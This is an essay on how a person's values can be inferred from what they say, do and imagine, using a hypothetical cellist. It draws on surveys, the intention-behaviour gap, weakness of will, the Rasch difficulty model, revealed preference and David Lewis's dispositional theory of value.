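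This weakens the Swedish result but doesn't fully explain it. Hall and colleagues asked their participants increasingly specific questions afterwards, and only about 4% of the reversals were reported at that stage. A wider pupil also doesn't prove that someone consciously noticed anything. Still, some people may have stayed quiet about the photographs out of politeness or confusion, and so may some people in the park.

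### Eighty dollars for any number of birds

People who answer honestly can also give figures that are hard to take literally. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Some heard that covering the ponds with nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If these sums measured how much people valued the birds, each bird was worth 4 cents to those who heard 2,000 and less than a twentieth of a cent to those who heard 200,000.

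One explanation, defended by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others, is that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and name a sum that matches how they feel about it, so the number of birds makes little difference. People may also be paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. If so, their answers show that they care about helping, but not how much they care about birds.

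Critics of the study blame its design. Desvousges and colleagues recruited people in shopping malls and told them what share of the bird population would be saved, which was well under 1% in the first group and about 2% in the third. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of the flocks might reasonably think that all three programmes do roughly the same amount of good. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed other surveys of this kind and found that, in most of them, people offered more for larger benefits. But their offers may still increase by much less than the benefits do.

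The value people place on things also needn't rise in proportion to their number. Ines values her cello, but she wouldn't pay a hundred times as much for a hundred cellos. The survey is a problem for anyone who wants to put a price on each bird, but less so for someone who only wants to know whether people value birds at all.

The choice of options can also change the answer. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart classified people as materialists or postmaterialists by the goals they chose for their country. Schwartz cites research in which replacing the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people fell into each group. The jobs option produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices option produced more when inflation was high. Schwartz also points out that an intolerant member of a fringe group might choose "protecting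 freedom of speech" because he fears the government. Anyone who took that choice as a sign of tolerance would attribute to him nearly the opposite of his actual values.

### How steady the answers are

Answers about broad values are more stable than these examples might suggest. Schwartz reports two studies in which students filled in the portrait questionnaire twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany. The correlations between the first and second scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 for the ten values. Israeli students also completed both of his questionnaires, and their two scores for the same value correlated at between 0.44 and 0.70. Each value's score on one questionnaire correlated more strongly with its own score on the other than with the score for any different value. The results therefore don't depend heavily on whether people rate abstract principles or compare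 themselves with imaginary strangers.

Schwartz also reports that people who present themselves as having the qualities their society admires are no more likely than others to rate values as important. This addresses the worry that people only say what sounds good.

But a stable answer can still be wrong. If Ines's answer comes from the image of herself as a musician that she formed at twelve, she will give the same answer in March and again only six weeks later in May.

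Reports by other people are a partial check on what someone says they value. Henrik Dobewall and colleagues compared Estonians' ratings of their own values with ratings by people who knew them well, and found moderate agreement. If people mostly invented their descriptions on the spot, their friends would have trouble matching them. But friends learn about a person's values partly from what that person tells them. If Ines has told everyone for years that she lives for music, they may repeat her mistake. Her daughter, who can hear whether she plays at home, would be a more useful witness than a colleague who has only heard her talk about it.

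### Whether saying it helps to make it true

So far, we have treated Ines's remark "the cello matters to me" as a report that can be right or wrong, like "I weigh sixty kilos". Some philosophers think that such statements often express an attitude instead. Someone can fake a groan of pain, but the groan can't be a mistake about whether they are in pain. If Ines's remark is like this, it shows her attachment to the cello directly, and we should ask whether it is sincere, not whether she has examined herself carefully.

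The philosopher Richard Moran defends a third view in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Someone who wants to know whether she believes it will rain usually looks at the sky rather than searching her mind for a belief, and in deciding whether it will rain, she makes up her mind what to believe. Moran calls a statement made this way an avowal, and holds that it commits the speaker. He contrasts this with a woman in psychoanalysis who accepts, on her analyst's evidence, that she feels betrayed by her brother. When she considers whether her brother betrayed her, she concludes that he didn't, so she can report the feeling, as her analyst can, but can't avow it.

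On this view, Ines answers the question by thinking about the cello rather than about herself. She considers what the music is like and what it would mean to give it up, and then decides whether to go on treating it as important. If she decides to, her answer partly settles whether she values it. Before her friend asked, there may have been no definite fact about whether she still valued the cello or only remembered valuing it.

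This is a difficulty for defining values by their effects. An effect has to come from something that already existed, but on Moran's view, stating a value can help to create it. Ines's statement may then be better evidence of what she will value next month than of what she valued last month. A friend who asks about her values may therefore change them.

An experiment by Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, suggests that people's attitudes can change when they are misled about what they said earlier. The researchers asked 140 people to rate political proposals, such as free homework help for all pupils, on a tablet. The software secretly moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Some participants only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to explain them. Participants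 corrected only half of the changes. When they rated the same proposals again a week later, their attitudes had shifted toward the altered answers, considerably more so among those who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

Moran would probably not count all of this as commitment. People who only confirmed a false answer may have inferred that they believed it, much as the woman learns about her feelings from her analyst. Those who argued for the answer came closer to making up their minds, because they had to think about homework and not just themselves. The experiment concerned opinions on policy, and people can probably argue themselves into supporting a policy more easily than into loving an instrument.

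That points to a limit in applying Moran's view to values. Ines can decide that the cello deserves her attention, but she can't decide to be moved by a recital. Rafael, who denies that following football is worthwhile, wouldn't avow valuing it, yet he still cares who wins. By contrast, Barak can sincerely commit himself to his partnership with Abby but, in his depression, can't make himself feel much about it. If valuing requires feeling as well as commitment, his statement provides only the commitment. It still gives Abby something to hold him to, which a report about his state of mind would not.

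Ines's friend could find out which kind of statement Ines made by pointing out that she hardly ever plays. If Ines meant it as a report, she might say that the cello must matter less than she thought. If she was making a commitment, she is more likely to feel she has let herself down and to think about getting the cello tuned. If she just says again that music is her life and changes the subject, she may be repeating something she decided at twelve.

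## The gap between what people say they value and what they do

For about ninety years, researchers have studied gaps like the one between Ines's words and her playing. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread. They stopped at 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of those that replied said no. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed the studies that had followed and, according to Schwarz (2007), found that attitudes explained little of what people did.

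More recent figures are higher but still modest. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combines results from studies that measured people's attitudes or intentions first and their behaviour later. An attitude here is an overall evaluation of doing something, such as a rating of regular exercise from "bad" to "good", and an intention is a decision to do it. Attitudes correlated with later behaviour at 0.30 across 426 studies, and intentions at 0.42 across 465. When researchers accounted for past behaviour, the figures fell to 0.14 and 0.22, so attitudes are better for identifying people who already exercise than people who are about to start.

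### What a correlation means for one person

Suppose we pick two people at random, and one has a more favourable attitude to exercise than the other. If attitude and exercise both follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the chance that this person also exercises more is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With a correlation of 0.30, the chance of ranking two people correctly is about 60%, and with 0.42 it is about 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the correlation is 0.30, someone whose attitude is more favourable than 84% of other people's has a 38% chance of exercising less than average. McDermott (2016) cites an older and higher correlation for intentions, 0.53, which accounts for 28% of the variation in behaviour but only raises the chance of a correct ranking to 68%.

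A correlation also doesn't measure how far people fall short of what they say. If everyone practised exactly a fifth as much as they intended, intentions and practice would correlate perfectly. To see who falls short, researchers have to sort people into groups. Prestwich (2015) describes a scheme by Orbell and Sheeran that sorts people into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they did. The mismatched groups are those who intended to act but didn't and those who acted without intending to. Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb estimate in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that people carry out their intentions about half the time.

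The second kind of mismatch matters more for values than one might expect. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared the ten broad values in Schwartz's questionnaire with common, recurrent behaviours that express them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviours. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were marginally related.

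Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain much of the difference. Nearly everyone holds doors and helps colleagues because other people expect it, so these acts are weak evidence of who values kindness. Nobody expects people to take up skydiving, so those who do probably like excitement. The weak result for benevolence may therefore come mainly from people who act kindly without caring much about kindness, rather than from people who care about it but fail to act.

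Researchers have usually found weak to moderate relations between values and behaviour. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that the relation is stronger among people who rate a value highly than among those who don't. This held even for behaviour that circumstances tightly constrain, such as how much people spend on clothes and shoes. If the same is true of valuing particular things, such as the cello, Ines's two sessions a year are harder to dismiss, because she rates the cello very highly.

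However, like many others, the study relied on people's reports of their own behaviour. According to *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, people's values match their own reports of their behaviour more closely than they match their real behaviour or other people's reports of it, partly because people want to appear consistent. Ines, for example, might well remember playing once a month.

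### Changing people's intentions

Correlations can't show whether intentions cause behaviour, because people may intend to do what they already do out of habit. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran therefore analysed 47 experiments that randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. This means the average treated person had stronger intentions than about 75% of untreated people but scored higher than only about 64% of them on behaviour.

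Conner and Norman compare this with three other reviews of experiments. The figures are average differences between treated and untreated groups, in standard deviations.

| What the experiments changed | Experiments or treatments | Change in attitude or intention | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions, various behaviours | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Intentions, exercise or diet | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
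| Intentions, exercise only | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Attitudes, various behaviours | 87 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Behaviour changed less than intentions did in every review. These figures may still overstate how much intentions affect behaviour, because Webb and Sheeran found 15 experiments in which the treatment hardly changed intentions (0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20. Some treatments must have worked in another way, perhaps by making people more confident that they could succeed.

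Behavior can also influence values. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (2025) followed primary-school pupils and found, for example, that those who behaved more supportively went on to give more importance to values such as caring for others. If adults are similar, Ines's long neglect of the cello could be a cause of her values as well as an effect of them, making the cello matter less to her.

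### Promised and actual payments

Economists measure a similar gap, called hypothetical bias, by comparing what some people say they would pay for something with what others actually pay. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* combines 462 observations from 87 studies and finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about two. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found a much smaller average overstatement of 21%. The gap is probably smaller partly because people are used to buying consumer goods, while almost nobody has practice paying for something like the protection of a lake.

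On the higher estimate, the people who offered $80 to save birds from oil ponds might really have paid $40. That difference would matter a great deal to an economist pricing the nets, but it wouldn't show that these people don't value birds. If everyone doubled every sum, their sums would still rank what they care about in the same order. The more serious problem is that people may exaggerate what they would pay for some things more than for others, and it seems especially easy to be generous to a worthy cause when no one is collecting the money.

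### Explanations for the gap

Ines's conduct could fall short of her words for at least six reasons, and each would lead us to expect something different from her.

| Explanation | What would be true of Ines | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | She doesn't care about the cello but likes people to think she does | She stops mentioning it among people she has no wish to impress |
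| Weakness of will | She thinks she should play tonight, could play, and picks up her phone | She regrets it afterwards and tries to bind herself, for example by leaving the phone at work |
| Lack of means | She has no energy, no time or no playable cello | She plays once she has them |
| Conflict with other values | Her daughter or her job matters more | She spends her evenings on those things and would do so again |
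| A statement too general to predict one act | The cello matters to her in ways that don't require her to play it often | She pays for lessons, goes to recitals and looks after the instrument |
| A different value | She values being thought of as a musician, or the rest she gets on the sofa | She gives up playing without regret as long as she keeps the other thing |

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they don't all fit her equally well. A conflict between values would explain an evening spent helping with homework, but not three hours on her phone, since she never says that time on her phone is important. Lack of means explains the evenings when she is exhausted, though that explanation would be more convincing if she played on holiday.

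Studies of other people provide some evidence for several of these explanations. Conner and Norman report that conflict with another goal weakened the link between intending to exercise and exercising in six of nine tests. People in poorer circumstances act on their intentions to live healthily less often than better-off people do, probably because the same goal demands more of them. In one study, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed steady and at 0.27 among people whose intentions fluctuated. Some people who seem to have failed to act on their intentions have therefore just changed their minds since they were asked.

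Broad statements predict single acts poorly because a person can act on the same value in many ways. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* cites work by Gregory Maio showing that Turkish people consider equality as important as people elsewhere do, but consider gender equality less important. Someone who predicted Turkish people's views on women's pay from their answers about equality in general would often be wrong. Broad statements are better at predicting many acts taken together. If a value correlates at only 0.2 with each of twenty acts, and the acts have nothing else in common, it will correlate at about 0.67 with the number of them a person performs. Ines's friends should therefore count the lessons and the recital tickets as well as the practice.

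Joe Edelman, who helped develop the interviews that produced values cards, explains the gap more generally by arguing that values are hard to live by. People may forget a value when it applies, discover that it has bad side effects, or have no room to act on it, as when a job or a strict social setting dictates what they do. Edelman objects to the idea that people's choices reveal what they really want, because it would imply that someone who lies out of fear for their job simply prefers dishonesty, and that nobody could help them live differently.

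This is a fair account of many failures, but people could use it to excuse almost anything. A man who has neglected his friends for thirty years can say that friendship is hard to live by. Edelman's description suggests a way to test this claim. People who forget one of their values tend to feel embarrassment or regret when they notice, and people with no room to act often feel that what they are doing is empty or fake. If the man feels none of this, and doesn't call his friends when he has a free afternoon, there is little reason to believe that he values friendship.

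### Weakness of will

Philosophers have argued since Socrates about whether anyone can knowingly do what they think is worse. Donald Davidson gave the standard modern description in 1970. A person acts weakly, or "incontinently", if they do one thing on purpose, believe they could do another instead, and judge that the other would be better, all things considered. Ines fits this description on any evening when she thinks "I really ought to play" and keeps scrolling.

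R. M. Hare held that someone who sincerely accepts that they ought to do something will do it if they are physically and psychologically able to. On his view, either Ines doesn't fully mean it when she says she ought to practise, or she can't put the phone down. This seems too strict, because she would put it down at once if the doorbell rang, and she may still mean what she says.

Richard Holton separates acting against one's judgment from weakness of will, which he takes to be giving up a resolution too readily. If Ines never resolved to practise, she hasn't been weak-willed in his sense, even if she often thinks practising would be better. This distinction helps in judging her values, because a resolution she makes every January and drops every February shows that she keeps wanting to play. If she hasn't made one in twenty years, she may be content with things as they are.

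People sometimes restrict their own choices because they expect to give in to temptation. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin studied a bank in the Philippines that offered customers an account they couldn't withdraw from until a set date or until their savings reached a target. Although the account paid no extra interest, 28% of those offered it signed up. They apparently expected to make withdrawals that they hoped to avoid. But the plan to save doesn't necessarily reflect a person's values better than a withdrawal would. A plan can be too strict, for example if it keeps a saver from helping to pay for a sister's wedding.

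Studies of attitudes suggest one reason why people fail to do what they think is worthwhile. People's ratings of how pleasant or interesting an activity is correlate with their behaviour at 0.30, while their ratings of how valuable or healthy it is correlate at 0.19. When researchers consider both together, only the ratings of pleasantness and interest predict changes in behaviour. Ines may love the cello and still find practising unpleasant, since it consists largely of scales and wrong notes. Whether she practises then probably depends more on her feelings about the next half hour than on her feelings about the cello.

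### Is the gap only a matter of difficulty?

Florian Kaiser, Katarzyna Byrka and Terry Hartig argued in 2010 that much of the gap is an illusion. They revived an idea that the psychologist Donald Campbell had put forward in 1963. Campbell thought that words and deeds come from the same disposition, but that some of them take more effort or courage than others. Writing "no" in reply to LaPiere's letter was easy. Turning away a polite couple who were already standing at the desk risked a scene. A mildly prejudiced hotel owner would do the first and not the second, just as a pupil might manage addition and fail at integration. Owners would have been truly inconsistent only if they turned the couple away in person and then wrote that Chinese guests were welcome. (LaPiere's evidence has another weakness, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk.)

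Campbell used a strict version of this idea, in which anyone who does a difficult thing also does everything easier. Kaiser and his colleagues replaced it with a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, which deals in probabilities. If p is the chance that a person does something,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = strength of attitude − difficulty of the act

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. When strength and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. Suppose Ines's attitude to the cello has a strength of 1, her neighbour cares less, and her old teacher cares far more. All the numbers are invented.

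| Act | Difficulty | Neighbour (strength −1) | Ines (strength 1) | Teacher (strength 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that the cello matters | −2 | 73% | 95% | Over 99% |
| Accepting a free ticket to a recital | 0 | 27% | 73% | 98% |
| Practising every day | 2.5 | 3% | 18% | 82% |

Ines will most likely say that the cello matters and not practise daily, and there is no conflict to explain. The table also shows that we learn little from her statement, because the neighbour would probably say the same. Daily practice distinguishes the teacher from both of them.

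The model can also account for the phone. Reading it is about the easiest thing Ines could do, while telling a friend that it is one of the most important things in her life would be embarrassing. If reading it has a difficulty of −4 and calling it important has a difficulty of 2, then even with an attitude of strength −1 she has a 95% chance of reading it and a 5% chance of calling it important. Hours spent on something very easy are therefore weak evidence that a person values it.

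But Ines doesn't play even once a month, which is much easier than playing every day. If playing monthly has a difficulty of 0.5, someone with an attitude strength of 1 would do it 62% of the time. One failure could be chance, but if she also turns down free tickets and never tunes the instrument, her attitude is probably weaker than 1. In this model, failing to do something difficult is compatible with a strong attitude only if the person does most of the easier things.

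It also suggests an experiment in which Ines keeps the cello tuned and on a stand by the sofa. This might reduce the difficulty of daily practice from 2.5 to 1, which would raise her chance of practising from 18% to 50%. For someone with a strength of −2, the same change would raise the chance only from about 1% to 5%. If Ines still never plays, lack of means becomes a much less plausible explanation.

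#### Objections to the difficulty model

Campbell worried that the idea was circular, because if we infer Ines's attitude from what she does, we can't then explain what she does by her attitude. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, answer that researchers can measure the attitude with one set of responses and use it to predict different ones. They tested this with a survey of 2,257 Americans from the 1984 presidential election. They estimated each person's attitude from 44 opinions and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, and used it to predict how people later said they had voted. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 58% for guesses made without the attitudes.

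The reply works, but voting is a favourable case. It takes an hour, and at the polling station it is as easy to vote for one man as for the other. The result shows that feelings and opinions predict a choice well when the options are about equally difficult, but not that difficulty explains the gap when the options differ in difficulty as much as a cello and a phone.

Kaiser and Wilson also found that two attitudes, one toward each candidate, fitted the election data better than a single preference for Reagan over Mondale. The two correlated at only −0.44, so many people who liked Reagan didn't particularly dislike Mondale. Yet the single scale predicted votes almost as well. A measure can therefore predict what people do even when it combines two things they feel separately, such as love of the cello and pride in being a musician.

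A more damaging objection is that an act may not be about equally difficult for everyone in a given society, as the method assumes. Kaiser and Wilson say that researchers have to check this assumption each time, and for many environmental acts it seems reasonable. Recycling glass is easy for most people, cycling to work is harder, and doing without a car is harder still. But practising the cello is much harder for a tired parent with thin walls than for a retired teacher with a music room.

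But if each person can have their own difficulties, the model no longer rules anything out. Adding 2 to both Ines's strength and the difficulty of everything she does leaves all the probabilities unchanged. She could always claim that she loves the cello as much as her teacher does but faces greater obstacles. To test this claim, someone would need to measure the obstacles separately, for instance by counting her free hours or seeing what she does when the walls are thicker.

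"Difficulty" also covers too much. The pull of the phone and her daughter's need for help with homework both make practising less likely, and the model counts both simply as difficulty. It gives the same 18% to a woman who resolves to practise each morning and gives in each evening as to one who never thinks about it. Kaiser and his colleagues describe the link between attitude and behaviour as formal rather than causal, so the model was never meant to describe what goes on in her mind at ten in the evening. It can show that her words and conduct are compatible, but not which of the six explanations is right.

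### Revealed preference

Economists have often tried to avoid these questions by ignoring what people say. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that referred only to what they buy. If someone picks A when they could have had B, they have revealed a preference for A. The theory also requires consistency, so someone who has picked A over B must not pick B on another occasion when A is available. If a person's choices meet somewhat stronger consistency conditions, an economist can describe them all as if they came from a single ranking, without claiming that the ranking exists in the person's head.

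Ines's choices are a problem for the theory. On most evenings she picks the phone over the cello, but on two evenings a year she picks the cello. Either she is inconsistent, or the evenings offer different options, such as playing when rested and playing when worn out. The second explanation is sensible, but it requires the economist to decide which differences between evenings matter to her, and her choices alone don't settle that.

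Amartya Sen made a related criticism using the example of a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl. If there had been two, she would have taken one. She chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which looks inconsistent unless we know that she doesn't like to take the last one. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the person's aims or principles.

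In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued that economists use the word "preference" for too many things: what a person chooses, what would be good for that person, and what the person thinks best overall. These can differ because people sometimes act from what Sen called commitment. Someone may pay more for clothes made without child labour although the cheaper ones would suit them better. We can learn from their choice that they hold a principle, but very little about their own comfort. If we treated every choice as a sign of self-interest, we could not describe such a person.

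The savers in the Philippines chose to lock their money away, and some of them would presumably have chosen to take it out again a month later. An economist who looks only at choices has no reason to treat either choice as better evidence of what the savers want.

### The search for true preferences

Many economists now accept that people's choices are inconsistent, but still want to judge policies by what people prefer. Behavioural welfare economics tries to do this by correcting the choices first. Jahn and Beck explain that economists in this field look for "purified" preferences, which must be transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), complete (the person can compare any two options), stable over time, and independent of context. Economists take these purified preferences to show what the person really values. Governments use measures based on preferences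 to decide, for example, how much to spend on preventing climate change.

Suppose Ines takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front. The food's position seems irrelevant, so an economist who wants to purify her choices has to work out which she would choose if position didn't influence her.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this assumes an odd picture of the mind, in which an inner rational agent with perfectly orderly preferences is enclosed in a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they affect what she does. The economist would have to infer from her choice of cake what the inner agent wanted. Infante and his colleagues argue that our best psychological theories don't support the existence of such an agent.

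The objection is strong in cases like the cafeteria. Ines knows what is on both plates, so she has no mistake about the food to correct, and better reasoning wouldn't necessarily tell her which to take. She may never have had a settled preference, in which case there is no distortion to remove. The cello case is less clear, because her regrets suggest that how she spends some of her evenings goes against a fairly settled preference.

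Johanna Thoma replied in 2021 that economists can manage without the inner agent. In her view, people form preferences from more basic attitudes, which she calls desires. When the desires are definite enough to combine in only one correct way, the person's choices are orderly. When they are too vague for that, features of the situation help determine the choice, and economists should accept that there is no complete ranking to find. Ines may have a definite desire for her daughter to do well and only vague desires for music and for rest. An economist could then say that she prefers paying for lessons to buying a new phone, without saying how she should spend Tuesday evening.

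This view is more plausible than the idea of an inner agent who has an answer to everything. Its main weakness is that consistent choices don't necessarily express what a person desires. Someone with a strong habit might reach for her phone every evening and regret it every time.

Jahn and Beck point out that the critics and Thoma both assume that valuing is a state beneath a person's dispositions that other mental processes can act on, as in the layer account. Infante and his colleagues describe a mechanism that passes preferences to a second mechanism, which distorts them, and Thoma describes desires that a person combines into preferences. Someone who accepts the surface account would see no reason to look for such a state, and would wonder why an inner agent's output should have any authority over how a person lives.

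They suggest that purification could work without hidden states. Daniel Hausman had already proposed, in reply to Infante and his colleagues, that economists ask what a person would value if they were more coherent. On the surface account, economists could do this by looking at everything the person is disposed to feel, think and do, deciding what the person values on the whole, and then working out how the person would choose if their choices fitted their other dispositions. If most of Ines's dispositions favour the cello, her purified choice would be to play more.

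But the method needs a reason to correct her choices rather than her other dispositions. She would be just as coherent if she admitted that she no longer cares much about the cello and dropped it from her ideal life. Jahn and Beck let the majority of her dispositions decide, but the result depends on how one counts them. Calling the cello important and describing a life full of it might be two dispositions or one disposition expressed twice, and a thousand evenings on the sofa might count once or a thousand times.

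## Ideal scenarios: described ideals and valuing under ideal conditions

Hausman suggests that economists ask what Ines would value if she were more coherent, which is an ideal scenario. Ines described another when a friend asked about her ideal life and she said she would play the cello every day. In her scenario she stays much as she is but has better circumstances, whereas Hausman's changes Ines herself and may leave her circumstances the same.

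Ines's description of her ideal life is an ordinary effect of her valuing, and anyone who heard it can repeat it. Her idealised valuing is what she would value if she were more coherent, better informed or calmer, so a claim about it is a prediction about a version of her that may never exist. The two can differ because she might leave swimming out of her description only because she has never tried it, or include daily practice because she has forgotten how much of it was scales.

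### What people put in an ideal life

When people describe an ideal life, they can ignore tiredness, money and thin walls, so they can include things they value but find hard to act on. This is the main advantage of descriptions over conduct as evidence of values. But describing an ideal life requires no sacrifice, so Ines's neighbour, who cares only mildly about the cello, could include one in hers as easily as Ines could.

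People describing their ideals may also leave out things they take for granted, such as a room to sleep in, and things they value only because something is wrong with the world. A nurse who loves looking after the sick might describe an ideal world in which nobody falls ill. Someone who relied on that description would conclude that she doesn't value nursing. If they asked about her ideal life in the world as it is, she would probably describe a well-staffed ward.

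Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, discusses two letters from 1991 in which David Lewis drew a related distinction. In Lewis's sense, pursuing a value means trying to have it oneself, and promoting it means trying to make it widespread. Someone who pursues courage wants to be brave, while someone who promotes it wants many people to be brave. If Ines pursues playing the cello without promoting it, her ideal life will contain a lot of cello playing, but her ideal world may have no more cellists than the real one.

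### Whether ideals motivate people

Eli Tyre, who has catalogued the different meanings of "values", claims that the world a person imagines as best almost never motivates them much. He thinks it is often just a world that looks appealing from the outside.

Research on near and distant choices supports part of this. In a 1999 study, Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman let people choose films to watch. About two-thirds of those choosing for the same evening picked something light. Fewer than a third did so when choosing for an evening two weeks away, and the rest picked serious films such as *Schindler's List*. But these people expected to watch what they picked, so their higher aims did influence a real choice when the viewing was far enough away.

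The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman explain such results by suggesting that people judge distant events mainly by how worthwhile they are and near ones by how easy they are. In 2009, they, Tal Eyal and other colleagues found that people's ratings of their values predicted their intentions for the distant future better than their intentions for the near future. An ideal life is very distant, so we should expect Ines's description of one to match what she says is important. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both answers may come from the same way of thinking about distant things.

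Imagining an ideal can take the place of acting on it. Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer followed graduates looking for work. Those who had more positive fantasies about their careers sent out fewer applications and earned less two years later. But Julian Fernando and colleagues reported in 2018 that asking people to think about a utopia strengthened their intentions to change society, apparently because they compared the utopia with the society they had. The study did not measure whether they acted on those intentions.

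Tyre's claim therefore seems roughly right about people who merely enjoy their ideals, but too sweeping to apply to everyone. Ines's friend could find out more by asking what stops her from living that way now. If Ines starts working out where she could practise without annoying the neighbours, her ideal influences her to some extent.

### Mistakes about how an ideal life would feel

People also make mistakes when predicting what they would enjoy, which psychologists call affective forecasting errors. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied university students who were assigned housing by lottery. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one, but a year later the two groups were about equally happy. They had thought too much about what differed between the houses, such as location, and too little about what was similar, such as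 the chance to make friends. Ines may likewise picture the music and forget that she would still have a job, a phone and winter colds.

Such studies may exaggerate the problem. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people asked to predict how they will feel after an event often predict how they will feel about it, whereas researchers later ask how they feel in general. When the two questions matched, people predicted the strength of their feelings fairly well. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this, pointing to studies in which the errors remained.

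Even so, imagining an experience may not be the best way to predict how much you will enjoy it. Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a man. Women who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him made better predictions than women who had seen his photograph and profile. By the same reasoning, Ines might learn more about daily practice by asking an amateur cellist than by picturing it.

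All of this concerns enjoyment, but people can value things they don't enjoy. Suppose Ines includes daily practice in her ideal life, expecting to enjoy it, and then finds it mostly dull. If she included it only for the pleasure, she will now take it out. If she keeps it, her forecast was wrong, but her description was still good evidence that she values playing. To know which she would do, we have to know what she would value if she were better informed, which is a question about idealised valuing.

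### Lewis's definition

Lewis used improved conditions to define values themselves, as the things we would be disposed to value in ideal conditions. He fills in the parts of this definition roughly as follows:

1. To value a thing is to desire to desire it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* adds that this desire has to be intrinsic. If Ines wished she wanted to play only because her doctor had recommended a hobby, that wouldn't count.
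2. The things that can be values are the things people can desire. Lewis thinks of these as ways a person might be, such as being someone who plays every day, or being someone who lives in a world without war.
3. Conditions are ideal when a person imagines, as fully as a human being can, what it would be like if the thing were real.
4. "We" are the speaker and the people who share the speaker's dispositions. In the extreme case, as Nolan notes, speakers may be talking only about themselves.

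Lewis chose imaginative acquaintance because people can value things they barely understand. His examples include the life of a free spirit, bound by no law, custom, loyalty or love. Admiring this life is poor evidence that it is worth having if the admirer hasn't imagined what living it day to day would be like. Facts alone don't solve the problem. Ines could read that amateur quartets meet weekly, earn nothing and argue about tempo, and still have no idea what it is like to hold a bass line under three other players.

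The definition of "we" causes trouble when people disagree. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's, which must say what follows if people's responses don't converge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis hoped that people have enough in common for a more or less fixed set of values to emerge. If the question is only about Ines's values, "we" can mean Ines alone, and other people's disagreement no longer matters.

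That adaptation changes the definition's purpose. Lewis was defining roughly what is good, rather than what a particular person values. Applied to Ines alone, his definition identifies what is worth valuing by her own standards, and she can be wrong about that. She may wish she longed for the life of a touring soloist, then lose that wish once she has fully imagined the airports and the fortieth performance of the same concerto. Until then, most people would say she does value that life.

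Lewis also worried that his theory makes what is good depend on what people happen to be like. He said it "comes too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different. He defended it by arguing that nobody can tell a detailed story in which something is a value even though we aren't disposed to value it. Svavarsdóttir replies that religious belief provides such a story, presumably one in which God decides what has value. This serious dispute about goodness matters less for Ines, since it is no surprise that she would have valued other things if her dispositions had been different.

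A more relevant difficulty is that idealised valuing may have little to do with what motivates Ines. Nolan points out that Lewis's link between value and motivation is indirect. Ines may not have fully imagined something she would value under ideal conditions, so she may not yet desire to desire it. Even if she desires to desire it, she may not desire it. An idealised value could therefore have no effect on her feelings, speech or conduct. That makes idealised valuing an odd addition to a list of effects, because the other items are observable.

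### Better reasoning and better advice

Lewis presented his definition at a 1989 symposium with Michael Smith and Mark Johnston. Smith proposed that an act is right if the agent would want to do it after deliberating according to principles of reason. One such principle might be that being able to relieve someone's pain counts in favour of doing so.

Smith explains how this differs from ordinary attachment using Philippa Foot's example of the people who defended Leningrad during the siege. They could have said that they loved Leningrad and not Berlin because they grew up there, without having to think that Berliners were making a mistake. But according to Smith, if people who fight for justice could say only that they were brought up to care about it, they would have no grounds for disapproving of someone who didn't care. He argues that they have to think justice deserves their devotion,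 for reasons that any rational creature could appreciate.

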